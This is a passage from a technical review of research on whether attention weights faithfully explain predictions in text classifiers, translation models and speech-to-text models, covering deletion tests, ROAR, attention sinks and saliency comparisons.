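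Jain and Wallace's search still found alternative weights for these tasks. One bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and for the question about Sandra, the search found different weights that changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the alternative weights in the question-answering examples fall on another occurrence of the correct word, and "garden" occurs twice in this story. Random shuffling will rarely move the weight to another occurrence in a long text, but a search can find one, so the same kind of model can be sensitive to shuffling and still have more than one set of weights that gives the right answer.

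Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the judges found them relevant in 84 per cent of IMDb reviews and 98.5 per cent of bAbI stories. With shuffled weights, the IMDb model answered correctly even though the highlighted words were irrelevant in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 14.5 per cent for bAbI. So people found the original maps sensible in both tasks, but the IMDb model could usually predict correctly without them, which is further evidence that a map's plausibility is a poor guide to its faithfulness.

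### Pretrained Transformers

The classifiers in this dispute have one attention layer with one set of weights per text. Jain and Wiegreffe point out that a language model with 40 layers and 40 heads produces about 160,000 sets of attention weights for an input of 100 tokens. Researchers often simplify this for BERT by showing only the final layer's attention from the special token whose vector goes to the classifier, combined across heads, for example by averaging. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe considered attention no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions of such models, but still important for studying how Transformers work in general.

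Shuffling attention weights has a stronger effect in Transformers than in a BiLSTM with a single attention layer. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT's layers, accuracy fell substantially even on single texts. A Transformer uses attention to build its vectors, so shuffling the weights in an early layer also changes the vectors that later layers receive, whereas Jain and Wallace's experiments kept the vectors fixed. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that BERT needs its attention layers to work properly, but it doesn't settle whether a map of one layer explains the prediction.

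In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention more selectively in GPT-2, OPT and two LLaMA models. They added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head. The largest constant raised the average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. If attention determined how much such tokens help the model, its predictions should have improved. Predictions did not change measurably in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model. The larger LLaMA model showed preliminary signs of harm, and the gains and losses in OPT roughly cancelled out.

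Other experiments in the same paper indicate that these tokens do matter. Inserting commas at clause boundaries improved the models' predictions, and in OPT, replacing prepositions did more harm than replacing other words at most distances. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. However, the change in attention was small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model. They also verified this change only over short distances, whereas they found no effect on predictions over longer ones.

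Some newer methods learn how to combine attention weights instead of using the raw weights as importance scores. AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removes random parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a weight for each attention head so that the combined attention scores predict those changes. *Jevidence* (2026) uses leave-one-out effects for the same purpose and includes attention from more positions in the prompt. Both methods assume that attention contains useful information about what a model relied on.

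## Text classifiers with attended words removed

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained classifiers but kept every word vector in the average. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) instead removed vectors from the average and recorded when the classifier changed its answer. Their classifiers are small by current standards, but later studies have reused the procedure.

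### The networks and the deletions

Serrano and Smith trained two kinds of network. A hierarchical attention network uses one attention layer to average the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and another to average the sentence vectors into a document vector. A flat attention network has a single attention layer over all the words. In both, a linear layer and a softmax turn the document vector into class probabilities. Serrano and Smith made deletions only at the last attention layer, so they removed whole sentences from the hierarchical networks and single words from the flat ones.

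The networks sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. IMDB reviews had ten possible ratings, compared with two classes in Jain and Wallace's study, and Amazon and Yelp reviews had five. Average text length ranged from 4 sentences (Amazon) to 16 (IMDB). For each dataset and each kind of network, Serrano and Smith trained one model with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder and one with no encoder, for a total of 24.

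To delete an item, the researchers set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one and reran the classification layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk towards zero as it never did in training. They did not rerun the encoder, because they wanted to isolate the attention layer. The test therefore checks only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering that layer, which is easier than explaining a prediction in terms of the original words.

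### Deleting one item

For each text, Serrano and Smith deleted the most attended item and, separately, another item chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of test texts for which each deletion changed the class predicted by the hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder.

| Dataset | Only the most attended sentence changed it | Only the random sentence changed it | Each changed it | Neither changed it |
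|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two deletions changed the prediction, it was the deletion of the most attended sentence about three times as often as the other on Amazon and nearly nine times as often on IMDB, so attention clearly did better than chance. But in most texts neither deletion changed the prediction. Deleting the most attended sentence changed the predicted rating in about one Amazon review in ten, even though the average review has only four sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that would each identify the topic.

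They also measured how far each deletion moved the class probabilities. Deleting the most attended item nearly always moved them more than the other deletion did, and most exceptions occurred when the two items had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

### Deleting items until the decision changes

If a ranking is good, deleting a few items from the top should change the decision. Serrano and Smith therefore deleted items in order of attention until the predicted class changed. They compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. The ideal comparison would have been with the smallest set of items that changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every possible subset.

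The gradient here is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises as one attention weight rises. Let sᵢₖ be the score of vector i for class k, pₖ the probability of class k, and m the predicted class. For a linear classification layer followed by a softmax, the gradient is

∂pₘ/∂aᵢ = pₘ(sᵢₘ − Σₖ pₖsᵢₖ)

The gradient is large when the vector favours the predicted class over the others. So the gradient ranking depends on what the vectors contain, the attention ranking depends on their weights, and the product ranking depends on both. In the three-item example from the introduction, the gradient and product rankings both start with item 2, and deleting it changes the answer from yes to no. The attention ranking starts with item 1. Deleting that item makes the yes stronger, so the answer changes only after the second deletion.

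Real classifiers often behaved the same way. Of the 24 models, 16 had an encoder. In 10 of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The attention ranking still often needed fewer deletions than the random order.

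The gradient ranking's lead did not come from its first item. In 14 of the 24 models, deleting the item with the largest gradient changed the decision less often than deleting the most attended one. We would expect this from the deletion formula, because deleting a vector with a tiny weight has little effect however strongly the vector favours a class. The product ranking picked a better first item than attention in every model. In the flat convolutional network for Amazon reviews, deleting its first word changed the decision in 35.4 per cent of texts, compared with 8.1 per cent for the most attended word.

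Many predictions stayed the same after a surprising number of deletions under every ranking. In several cases, the median text lost nearly all its vectors before the prediction changed, although a flat network usually has hundreds of them. A heatmap with five bright words is misleading for such a text, and a complete list of the words that kept the prediction from changing would be too long to be useful.

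The comparison favours gradients in one respect. Serrano and Smith calculated them for the predicted class, whereas an attention map is the same for every class and may highlight evidence against the predicted one. They acknowledge that attention might identify the items that push towards any class, but people usually consult a map to find out why the model chose a particular class. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

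### Why the encoder matters

A recurrent encoder can mix words across the whole text, while the convolutional encoder combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side. A flat network has no encoder, so each vector represents a single word. The next table shows the percentage of texts for which deleting the most attended word changed the decision in the flat networks.

| Encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
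|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Convolutional | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| None | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |

On the three review datasets, removing the most attended word had a larger effect when the encoder mixed less information between words. When more words were removed in sequence, decisions changed after far fewer deletions with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many vectors.

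Without an encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better. This is probably because most words in a text are weak evidence of its class, and averaging in their vectors would dilute the informative ones. When each vector represents one word, the network can limit this dilution only by giving uninformative words low weights, so training tends to align the weights with the scores.

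Random deletions also changed decisions sooner in most of the models without encoders, which suggests that part of the change occurred because their decisions were more fragile. These models were also less accurate, at 50.2 per cent on Amazon compared with 56.6 per cent for the flat recurrent network.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted attended words from the input and reran the whole model, which comes closer to testing what a heatmap over words implies. They used five of Jain and Wallace's datasets and placed a single attention layer on top of each encoder, including BERT. The figures below are averages over the datasets and over two ways of computing attention weights.

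| Encoder | Decisions changed by deleting the most attended word (%) | Words deleted before the decision changed, by attention (%) | By gradient (%) | By product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| LSTM | 6.2 | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| GRU | 6.2 | 57 | 46 | 43 |
| Convolutional | 9.3 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| Each word separately | 8.0 | 41 | 21 | 17 |

Attention again did better when the encoder mixed less information between words, and worst with BERT, but the gradient ranking did much better even when the encoder processed each word separately. Deleting words instead of vectors can't explain this difference from Serrano and Smith's result, because the two are equivalent in that case. The type of attention may explain some of it. Serrano and Smith used additive attention, which computes the raw scores with a small neural layer. Chrysostomou and Aletras also used scaled dot-product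 attention, the form found in Transformers, and it did considerably worse. On average, 60 per cent of the words had to be removed, compared with 44 per cent for additive attention.

They then tried to improve the explanations by multiplying each vector by a second learned score that depends on the word but not its context. With the simplest version, the share of words deleted under the product ranking fell from 44 to 20 per cent for the LSTM. Under the ranking by attention weights alone, it fell only from 44 to 39 per cent with additive attention, and removing the most attended word changed 7.3 per cent of decisions, down from 8.4. The second score now accounts for some of each word's influence, but an ordinary attention map doesn't show it.

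### Making the vectors more distinct

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, changed the encoder so that its vectors would resemble each other less. They measured the resemblance by conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean v̄ of all n vectors in the text:

conicity = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, v̄)

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point in the same direction. On the datasets used by Mohankumar and colleagues, an ordinary LSTM gave values between 0.43 and 0.77, whereas randomly directed vectors would give between 0.02 and 0.30. They reduced conicity in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new vector the part that points along the mean of the previous ones. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds a penalty for conicity during training. On IMDb, the penalty lowered conicity from 0.69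 to 0.08 and accuracy only from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy fell more on questions about CNN articles, from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent with the penalty and to 54.3 per cent with the orthogonal version.

When Mohankumar and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's deletions, the decisions of ordinary LSTMs on several datasets did not change until a large share of the vectors had been removed. The decisions of both modified encoders changed much sooner. On Yelp, punctuation received 28.6 per cent of the attention in the ordinary LSTM but only 3.1 per cent in the Diversity LSTM. These results support the view that context mixing is a large part of the problem. But the deletion test compared attention only with a random order, so ranking the vectors by gradient might still have found smaller sets whose removal changes the decision.

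Conicity is also an imperfect measure of whether the weights matter. That depends on how much the vectors' scores differ, and they can differ a lot or a little at any level of conicity.

For question answering, ordinary LSTMs already changed their decisions after only a few deletions. The answer in these tasks is a word or phrase from the passage, and the models tend to attend to it, so they can't answer correctly once its vector is removed. Vashishth and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they shuffled the weights in similar models. This is among the better evidence for cross-attention maps, because the question supplies the query and the heavily weighted vectors are necessary for the answer. But the map may reveal little beyond the answer. For example, one passage reads "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. A high weight on "garden"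 would not show whether the model had linked the garden to Sandra or to Daniel.

Paraphrase detection also uses two texts, but decisions changed only after many words had been removed. Mohankumar and colleagues explain that the model has to take the whole sentence into account. Some tasks may not have a short list of important words.

### How much the attended vectors reveal about the output

Another way to avoid the problems of deletion is to measure how much information each vector carries about the prediction. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, did this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

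I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) ln[p(h, y) / (p(h)p(y))]

Here H is a vector and Y is the model's output. Wen and colleagues collected the most attended vector from every text, then the second most attended, and so on. They clustered the vectors to estimate the probabilities and calculated the mutual information for each rank. They then used a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks to check whether higher attention went with more information.

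The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. A BiLSTM with additive attention reached 0.92. The correlation was lower for question answering and for inference between two sentences, and the ranking was unreliable when the weights were nearly equal. Wen and colleagues also froze the vectors and trained a new attention layer on them, which produced the same high correlation, so the layer learns to put weight on informative vectors.

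This result is more favourable to attention than the deletion tests, but the two are compatible. The information scores describe each rank across a whole dataset, so they are weak evidence about any single text. A vector can also carry a lot of information about the output without being necessary for it, particularly if the encoder has copied that information elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues trained adversarial models like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter, τ fell by at most 0.09, even though the adversaries' weights were often very different from the originals. Wen and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different maps and both score well on this measure.

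### Problems with deletion and two remedies

A deletion can change a prediction merely by producing an input unlike the training data. Serrano and Smith's rescaling reduces this risk, but an average of the few least attended vectors in a text is still an unusual input for the classification layer. Deletion can also understate importance. If either of two sentences is enough for the decision, deleting only one has no effect, so both can look unimportant.

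Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), for use with image classifiers. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the highest-ranked 10 per cent of words throughout the dataset, train a new model on the masked texts, and repeat this for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on. Because the new models are trained on masked texts, the masks are now familiar input. If accuracy falls further than it does after random masking, the ranking is faithful to some degree.

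Retraining makes redundant words a bigger problem, however. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a new model can learn to rely on the second sentence once "great" is masked, so a word ranking that is faithful to the original model might appear unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the ranking with each new model before masking more words, and call this Recursive ROAR. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable informative features, Recursive ROAR reproduced the correct result, while ordinary ROAR did not.

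Each ranking's score is the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word masked. Higher is better, and a score of zero or less means that the ranking did no better than random masking. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The scores for BiLSTM classifiers with attention follow.

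| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

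Attention is among the best measures on every dataset except SST, including four tasks in which the query comes from a second text. This is a much better result for attention than Serrano and Smith found. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, but that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model.

This is not clearly a reversal. Serrano and Smith took gradients with respect to the attention weights, while Madsen and colleagues took them with respect to the input words. The plain gradient score in the table also ignores direction, so it ranks words that count against the decision as highly as words that support it.

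Masking can also leak the correct label. If a ranking for negative reviews puts "bad" at the top, the masked dataset will contain "bad" mostly in positive reviews, and a new model can exploit this. Madsen and colleagues note that such leaks can make a ranking look less faithful but not more. They computed the gradients for the correct label, whereas attention weights don't depend on the class, so the leak may well have hurt the gradient methods more.

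The largest limitation of Recursive ROAR is that retraining produces new models, so the method evaluates an architecture and a task. A hospital with one trained classifier could not use it to find out whether that classifier's maps are faithful. Deleting words without retraining the model tests this more directly, and the results for raw attention remain poor, as in Cunningham and Cirone's comparison of language models.

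Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, proposed a way to avoid retraining. They fine-tune a language model on batches in which half of the texts are intact and the other half have a random share of their words masked, anywhere from none to all. The model can then handle masked text, so they can run deletion tests on the same model that people will use. Before trusting a result, they also check statistically whether the model's internal vectors for the masked texts resemble those from validation texts with random masking. This check can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.

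They applied the method to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 16 datasets. Rankings based on masking words were generally more faithful than rankings based on gradients. The rankings they describe do not include attention weights, so the experiment does not show how faithful attention would be. The 2021 study gave no attention results for RoBERTa because there is no single way to combine the model's many attention heads into one score per word. The method also has to be part of fine-tuning, so it can't assess a model that has already been fine-tuned without it.

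Even with these remedies, decision changes are not a suitable measure for every task. Serrano and Smith chose classification with five or ten classes because a changed decision is meaningful when there are so few options. A translation model chooses each word from a large vocabulary, so almost any deletion might make it replace one acceptable word with another. For such models, researchers need a finer measure of how much each part of the input contributed.

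## Speech recognition and translation models

A model that translates text or transcribes speech computes a separate row of attention weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Researchers first judged these weights by whether they paired words with their translations, and later by whether they reflected what the model relied on.

### Attention as word alignment

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a recurrent English–French model so that the encoder did not have to compress a whole sentence into one vector. They described each weight both as the probability that an output word translates a given source word and as a measure of how important that source word's vector was in producing the output. In their examples, the two descriptions seemed to agree. When the model translated "European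 Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights skipped two words to align "zone" with "Area", then moved back one word at a time. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" covered both English words, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

A translation model's attention can differ from the alignment between source and translated words. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of six translation systems with the output of fast-align, a statistical program that pairs words across two texts. In five systems, the most attended source word was the one fast-align had chosen between 72.5 and 78.0 per cent of the time, but in the German–English system the figure was only 14.9 per cent. In their German–English example, every alignment appeared to be off by one position.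 The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift.

Context mixing in the recurrent encoder may have caused these errors, if the vector next to a word held enough information to translate it. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) identifies another source of error: the decoder computes its weights before it knows the output word they will be matched with. The paper reports that an ordinary Transformer's weights are enough to produce accurate alignments when they are taken from the right decoding step and layer.

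But a map's agreement with the correct alignment is mainly evidence that the map is plausible. An alignment records which words mean the same thing, and a bilingual person can produce one without seeing the model. A faithful map may differ from it for good reason. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) presents evidence that attention departs from alignment because the model also attends to context words that influence the translation. For example, a model translating a verb may need the subject and object to choose the right sense. A map that showed this would be more informative about the model but score worse as an alignment.

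### Changing the weights of a translation model

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested faithfulness more directly. They changed the attention weights of a trained recurrent German–English model at one output word at a time and checked whether it still produced the same word. In one sentence, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when it produced "accessible". It still produced "accessible" when they gave "verfügbar" no weight and "alle" ("everyone") the most.

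| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged (%) | Content words unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33 | 6 |
| Make them all equal | 53 | 11 |
| Remove the most attended word | 52 | 15 |
| Any of the three changes above | 68 | 21 |
| Keep only the most attended word | 71 | 83 |

Function words such as "the" and "of" made up 68 per cent of the output. So for just over half of all output words, at least one of the first three changes made no difference. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain the model's decisions.

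For content words, though, their figures support attention fairly well. Removing the most attended vector changed 85 per cent of these words, and keeping only that vector preserved 83 per cent, so it was usually necessary and nearly sufficient. In Serrano and Smith's hierarchical classifiers, by comparison, deleting the most attended sentence changed roughly one decision in ten. Part of the difference must come from the translation model's much larger set of possible outputs. Deleting a random source word for comparison would have shown how large that part is.

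For function words, by contrast, it often doesn't matter which source word has the most attention weight. The model still ended the sentence at the same point in 94 per cent of cases, and a decoder can often predict a word like "of" from what it has already written. It does need something from the source, because with all the attention weights set to zero, only 9 per cent of function words stayed the same, and these were all commas.

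### Attention sinks

A decoder's cross-attention weights must sum to one even when it needs little from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that a German–English Transformer then puts much of the weight on the source's end-of-sentence token or final full stop. A position that collects weight regardless of its content is called an attention sink. In the layer with the best alignments, 60.6 per cent of the alignment errors came from wrongly aligning words with these two tokens.

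Like the separator in BERT, the end-of-sentence token added little to the weighted average because its value vector had almost zero length. The residual connection then passed on the decoder's own vector nearly unchanged, so the next word depended mainly on the translation so far. This happened when the model had to produce "gentlemen" after "ladies and". To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added random noise to either the source words or the words already translated, and measured how much the output probability varied. "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the words already translated and, according to gradients, on "ladies" in particular. When they trained the model with five random seeds, one run used the full stop as its sink instead.

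Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that cross-attention is well suited to explaining translation models, because the apparent errors show how the model balances the source against its own output. This holds only if the reader also knows the lengths of the value vectors, because a sink and an important word look the same on a heatmap.

Attention sinks also occur in speech systems. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied systems in which a language model uses self-attention to transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. The first token drew a lot of attention, and after the second layer, some tokens in the middle of the sequence did too. The first sink was already in the pretrained language model, while the others appeared during fine-tuning. Reducing the mid-sequence sinks lowered the error rate when the audio and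 video were heavily compressed, so a sink can also be a sign that the model is missing useful input.

### Comparing attention with saliency in speech models

Speech researchers often assume that cross-attention shows which sounds led to which words. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), an adapted version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, uses cross-attention weights to judge which 25-millisecond audio frames were important for each token, and derives the token's timestamp from those frames. *NPUsper* (2026), a system for running Whisper on mobile devices, likewise treats cross-attention as showing "which audio frames contribute to each generated token".

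Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, using models they trained. Each recording enters the model as a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers shorten the grid by a factor of four, so each step corresponds to 40 milliseconds. A Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolution, turns the steps into vectors, and a Transformer decoder attends to these vectors as it writes the text.

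The base model has 125 million parameters and was trained to transcribe English on about 3,000 hours of speech. Its decoder has six layers with eight attention heads each. Two larger models, called small (474 million parameters) and large (878 million), were trained on more than 150,000 hours of speech and can transcribe and translate both English and Italian. The test recordings come from debates in the European Parliament.

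As a reference, Papi and colleagues used a saliency method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, had designed for speech models. It works as follows:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches of neighbouring points with similar energy, at three levels of detail.
2. Set each patch to zero with a probability of one half, run the model on the result, and measure the KL divergence between the original and the new probabilities for the next token.
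3. Repeat this 20,000 times and give each point the average divergence over the runs in which it was set to zero.

If rₙ is the divergence in run n, and Mₙ(t, f) is 0 when the point at time t and frequency f was set to zero and 1 otherwise, the saliency of that point is

S(t, f) = Σₙ rₙ(1 − Mₙ(t, f)) / Σₙ (1 − Mₙ(t, f))

The models' training included spectrograms with parts set to zero, which reduces the problem, found in many deletion tests, that altered inputs differ from the training data.

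A saliency map of this kind has a score for each frequency at each time step, whereas attention has one weight per time step, so Papi and colleagues kept only the highest saliency score within each step. They then compared the two maps over all tokens and steps using Pearson's correlation ρ, which is 1 when one set of values increases linearly with the other and 0 when there is no linear relation. They preferred it to a rank correlation because rankings are sensitive to tiny differences among unimportant frames, the same noise that Jain and Wallace acknowledged in their own results.

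The correlations (ρ) compare saliency with attention weights that were standardised frame by frame to reduce the effect of sinks. Most papers print the raw heatmap, which might agree less well with saliency.

### Averaging over heads and layers

The table shows the results for the base model on English. The last column uses a second kind of saliency map, which measures the importance of the encoder's output vectors instead of the audio.

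| Decoder layer | Best single head, audio saliency | Average of heads, audio saliency | Average of heads, encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.443 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.521 | 0.578 | 0.745 |
| 6 | 0.517 | 0.588 | 0.693 |
| All layers averaged | – | 0.577 | 0.752 |

Attention in the first two layers was almost uncorrelated with saliency, and the worst single heads had correlations of about −0.02. A heatmap from an arbitrary head or layer is therefore an unreliable explanation. Averaging the heads of a layer gave a higher correlation than the layer's best head in every layer except layer 3, probably because averaging cancels out some noise in individual heads.

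Averaging is not guaranteed to bring this improvement, because it gives every head the same influence, although heads may differ a lot in how much they add to the output. The best layers also depend on the model. They were layers 4 and 5 of 6 in the small model and mostly layers 8 to 10 of 12 in the large one. Averaging over all layers was usually best or close to it, so it is a reasonable default when there are no saliency maps to compare with.

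### Measuring context mixing

Attention could disagree with the audio saliency because the encoder mixes context, or because the weights are a poor guide to how the decoder used the vectors. Context mixing can be severe. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (Yeh, Meng and Tang, 2025) cites a 2025 paper by Schmitt and colleagues titled *The Conformer encoder may reverse the time dimension*. If an encoder did that, an attention map laid over the recording would run backwards.

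To separate the two reasons, Papi and colleagues made the second kind of saliency map. They ran the encoder as usual, set each of its output vectors to zero with probability 0.7, and measured the effect on the next token, again repeating this 20,000 times. The decoder attends to these vectors, and the encoder has finished before the perturbation, so context mixing can't cause disagreement between this map and the attention weights. If the correlation rises, the encoder probably caused part of the earlier disagreement.

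It rose in every model and task. These are the correlations for attention averaged over all layers:

| Model and task | Audio saliency | Encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Base, English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| Small, English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| Small, English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| Small, Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Small, Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 |
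| Large, English transcription | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Large, English to Italian | 0.551 | 0.683 |

The consistent direction is good evidence that context mixing weakens the link between a map and the audio. The size of the effect is much less certain. Papi and colleagues put it at 6.6 to 16.7 per cent, but the correlations depend on how they made the saliency maps. On their development data, the correlation with encoder-output saliency rose from 0.543 to 0.746 when they raised the probability of removing a vector from 0.1 to 0.7. That difference is larger than the rise of 0.175 in the base model. They sensibly chose 0.7 because it gave the best deletion score, but a different choice would have made the effect of context mixing look much smaller or even absent. The correlation between audio saliency and attention also fell from 0.572 to 0.459 when they averaged the saliency within each step instead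 of taking the maximum.

Their training method may also matter, because it included an extra loss that trained the encoder to predict the text, in order, from its own outputs. This loss could keep the encoder's vectors closer to the order of the words than they would be without it.

The correlations stay well below 1 even at the encoder's output, where the encoder can't be the reason. Some of the remaining gap may be error in the saliency maps. The rest must come from the contents of the vectors, the unequal influence of the heads, and the later layers, none of which the attention weights capture. In one example from the large model, the first words of an Italian translation, "È solo", had some attention weight on a stretch of audio that neither saliency map marked as relevant.

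An attention map over the audio also leaves out the text the decoder has already generated. Fucci and colleagues found that audio saliency was scattered for punctuation marks and for the word "years", which the model often predicted from a preceding number. A question mark depended on an earlier "what". The audio hardly mattered for such tokens, but an attention map doesn't show this.

### The deletion test and the cost of saliency

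Correlation with a saliency map is informative only if the map is accurate, so Papi and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the base model. They set the highest-ranked parts of the spectrogram to zero in steps of 5 per cent and recorded the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. A higher score is better because removing the top-ranked parts caused errors sooner. Attention scored 41.2, saliency reduced to one value per time step scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3.

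The first two scores are comparable because both come from removing whole time steps. Attention was worse at finding the steps that mattered. The full map's score comes from removing individual points in time and frequency, so removing the first 5 per cent can damage words throughout the recording. Its high score shows that the model relies on particular frequency bands, which an attention map over time can't display, but not that attention is less than half as faithful.

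The test may also be unfair to attention. An early mistake by a speech model can change all the words after it, so the test ranks the audio once for the whole sentence rather than for each token. Attention is probably most informative about which part of the recording goes with which token, and combining the map's rows into one ranking discards that information. Without a score for time steps removed at random, it is also hard to tell how much better than chance 41.2 is.

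A much stronger argument for attention maps is that they take far less time to compute than saliency maps. On a single graphics processor, the base model took about 2.5 minutes to transcribe the English test set and save its attention weights, while the saliency maps took about 27 hours, roughly 650 times as long. For the large model, attention took a few minutes and saliency took six to eight days. Few users could compute such saliency maps for every recording, although gradient-based methods need far fewer runs of the model. Papi and colleagues recommend attention as a quick additional clue, not as a replacement for saliency.

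### What "half explanation" means

The title of the paper comes from treating a correlation as a percentage. Papi and colleagues write that attention accounts for 49 to 63 per cent of the input's relevance, and for 52 to 75 per cent at the encoder's output. These figures are correlations multiplied by 100, which do not measure the share of relevance that attention accounts for.

The square of a correlation can be read as a share, because it is the proportion of the variance in one set of scores that a straight-line function of the other accounts for. Squaring 0.588 gives about 0.35, and squaring 0.752 gives about 0.57. On this reading, attention would provide about a third of an explanation of the input, not half. But a share of the variance is not the same as a share of the relevance, as a small example shows.

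| Audio frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only frame 3 matters here, and attention puts half its weight on that frame and half on frame 2. The correlation between attention and relevance is 0.577, which happens to equal the base model's value for all layers. Depending on the definition, attention captures 33 per cent of the relevance (the squared correlation), 50 per cent (the share of attention weight on frame 3), 58 per cent (the correlation) or 100 per cent (the share of relevance within the frames that attention highlights).

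It is also unclear how high a correlation should count as good. Random error in the saliency maps would keep ρ below 1 even for a perfect attention map. But because a transcript follows the recording in order, any map that marked when each word was spoken would probably correlate with saliency to some degree. A comparison with a map based on timing alone would show how much attention adds. Attention does at least follow changes in word order. When the large model translated "cheap money" as "denaro a buon mercato", which puts the noun first, both attention and saliency reflected the reordering.

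The paper's comparisons don't depend on the percentages. Later layers agree with saliency better than early ones, averages generally do better than single heads, and attention ranks time steps less well than saliency does. These results support the advice not to rely on attention alone, but they support "half" only as a loose word for "partial".

### Timestamps

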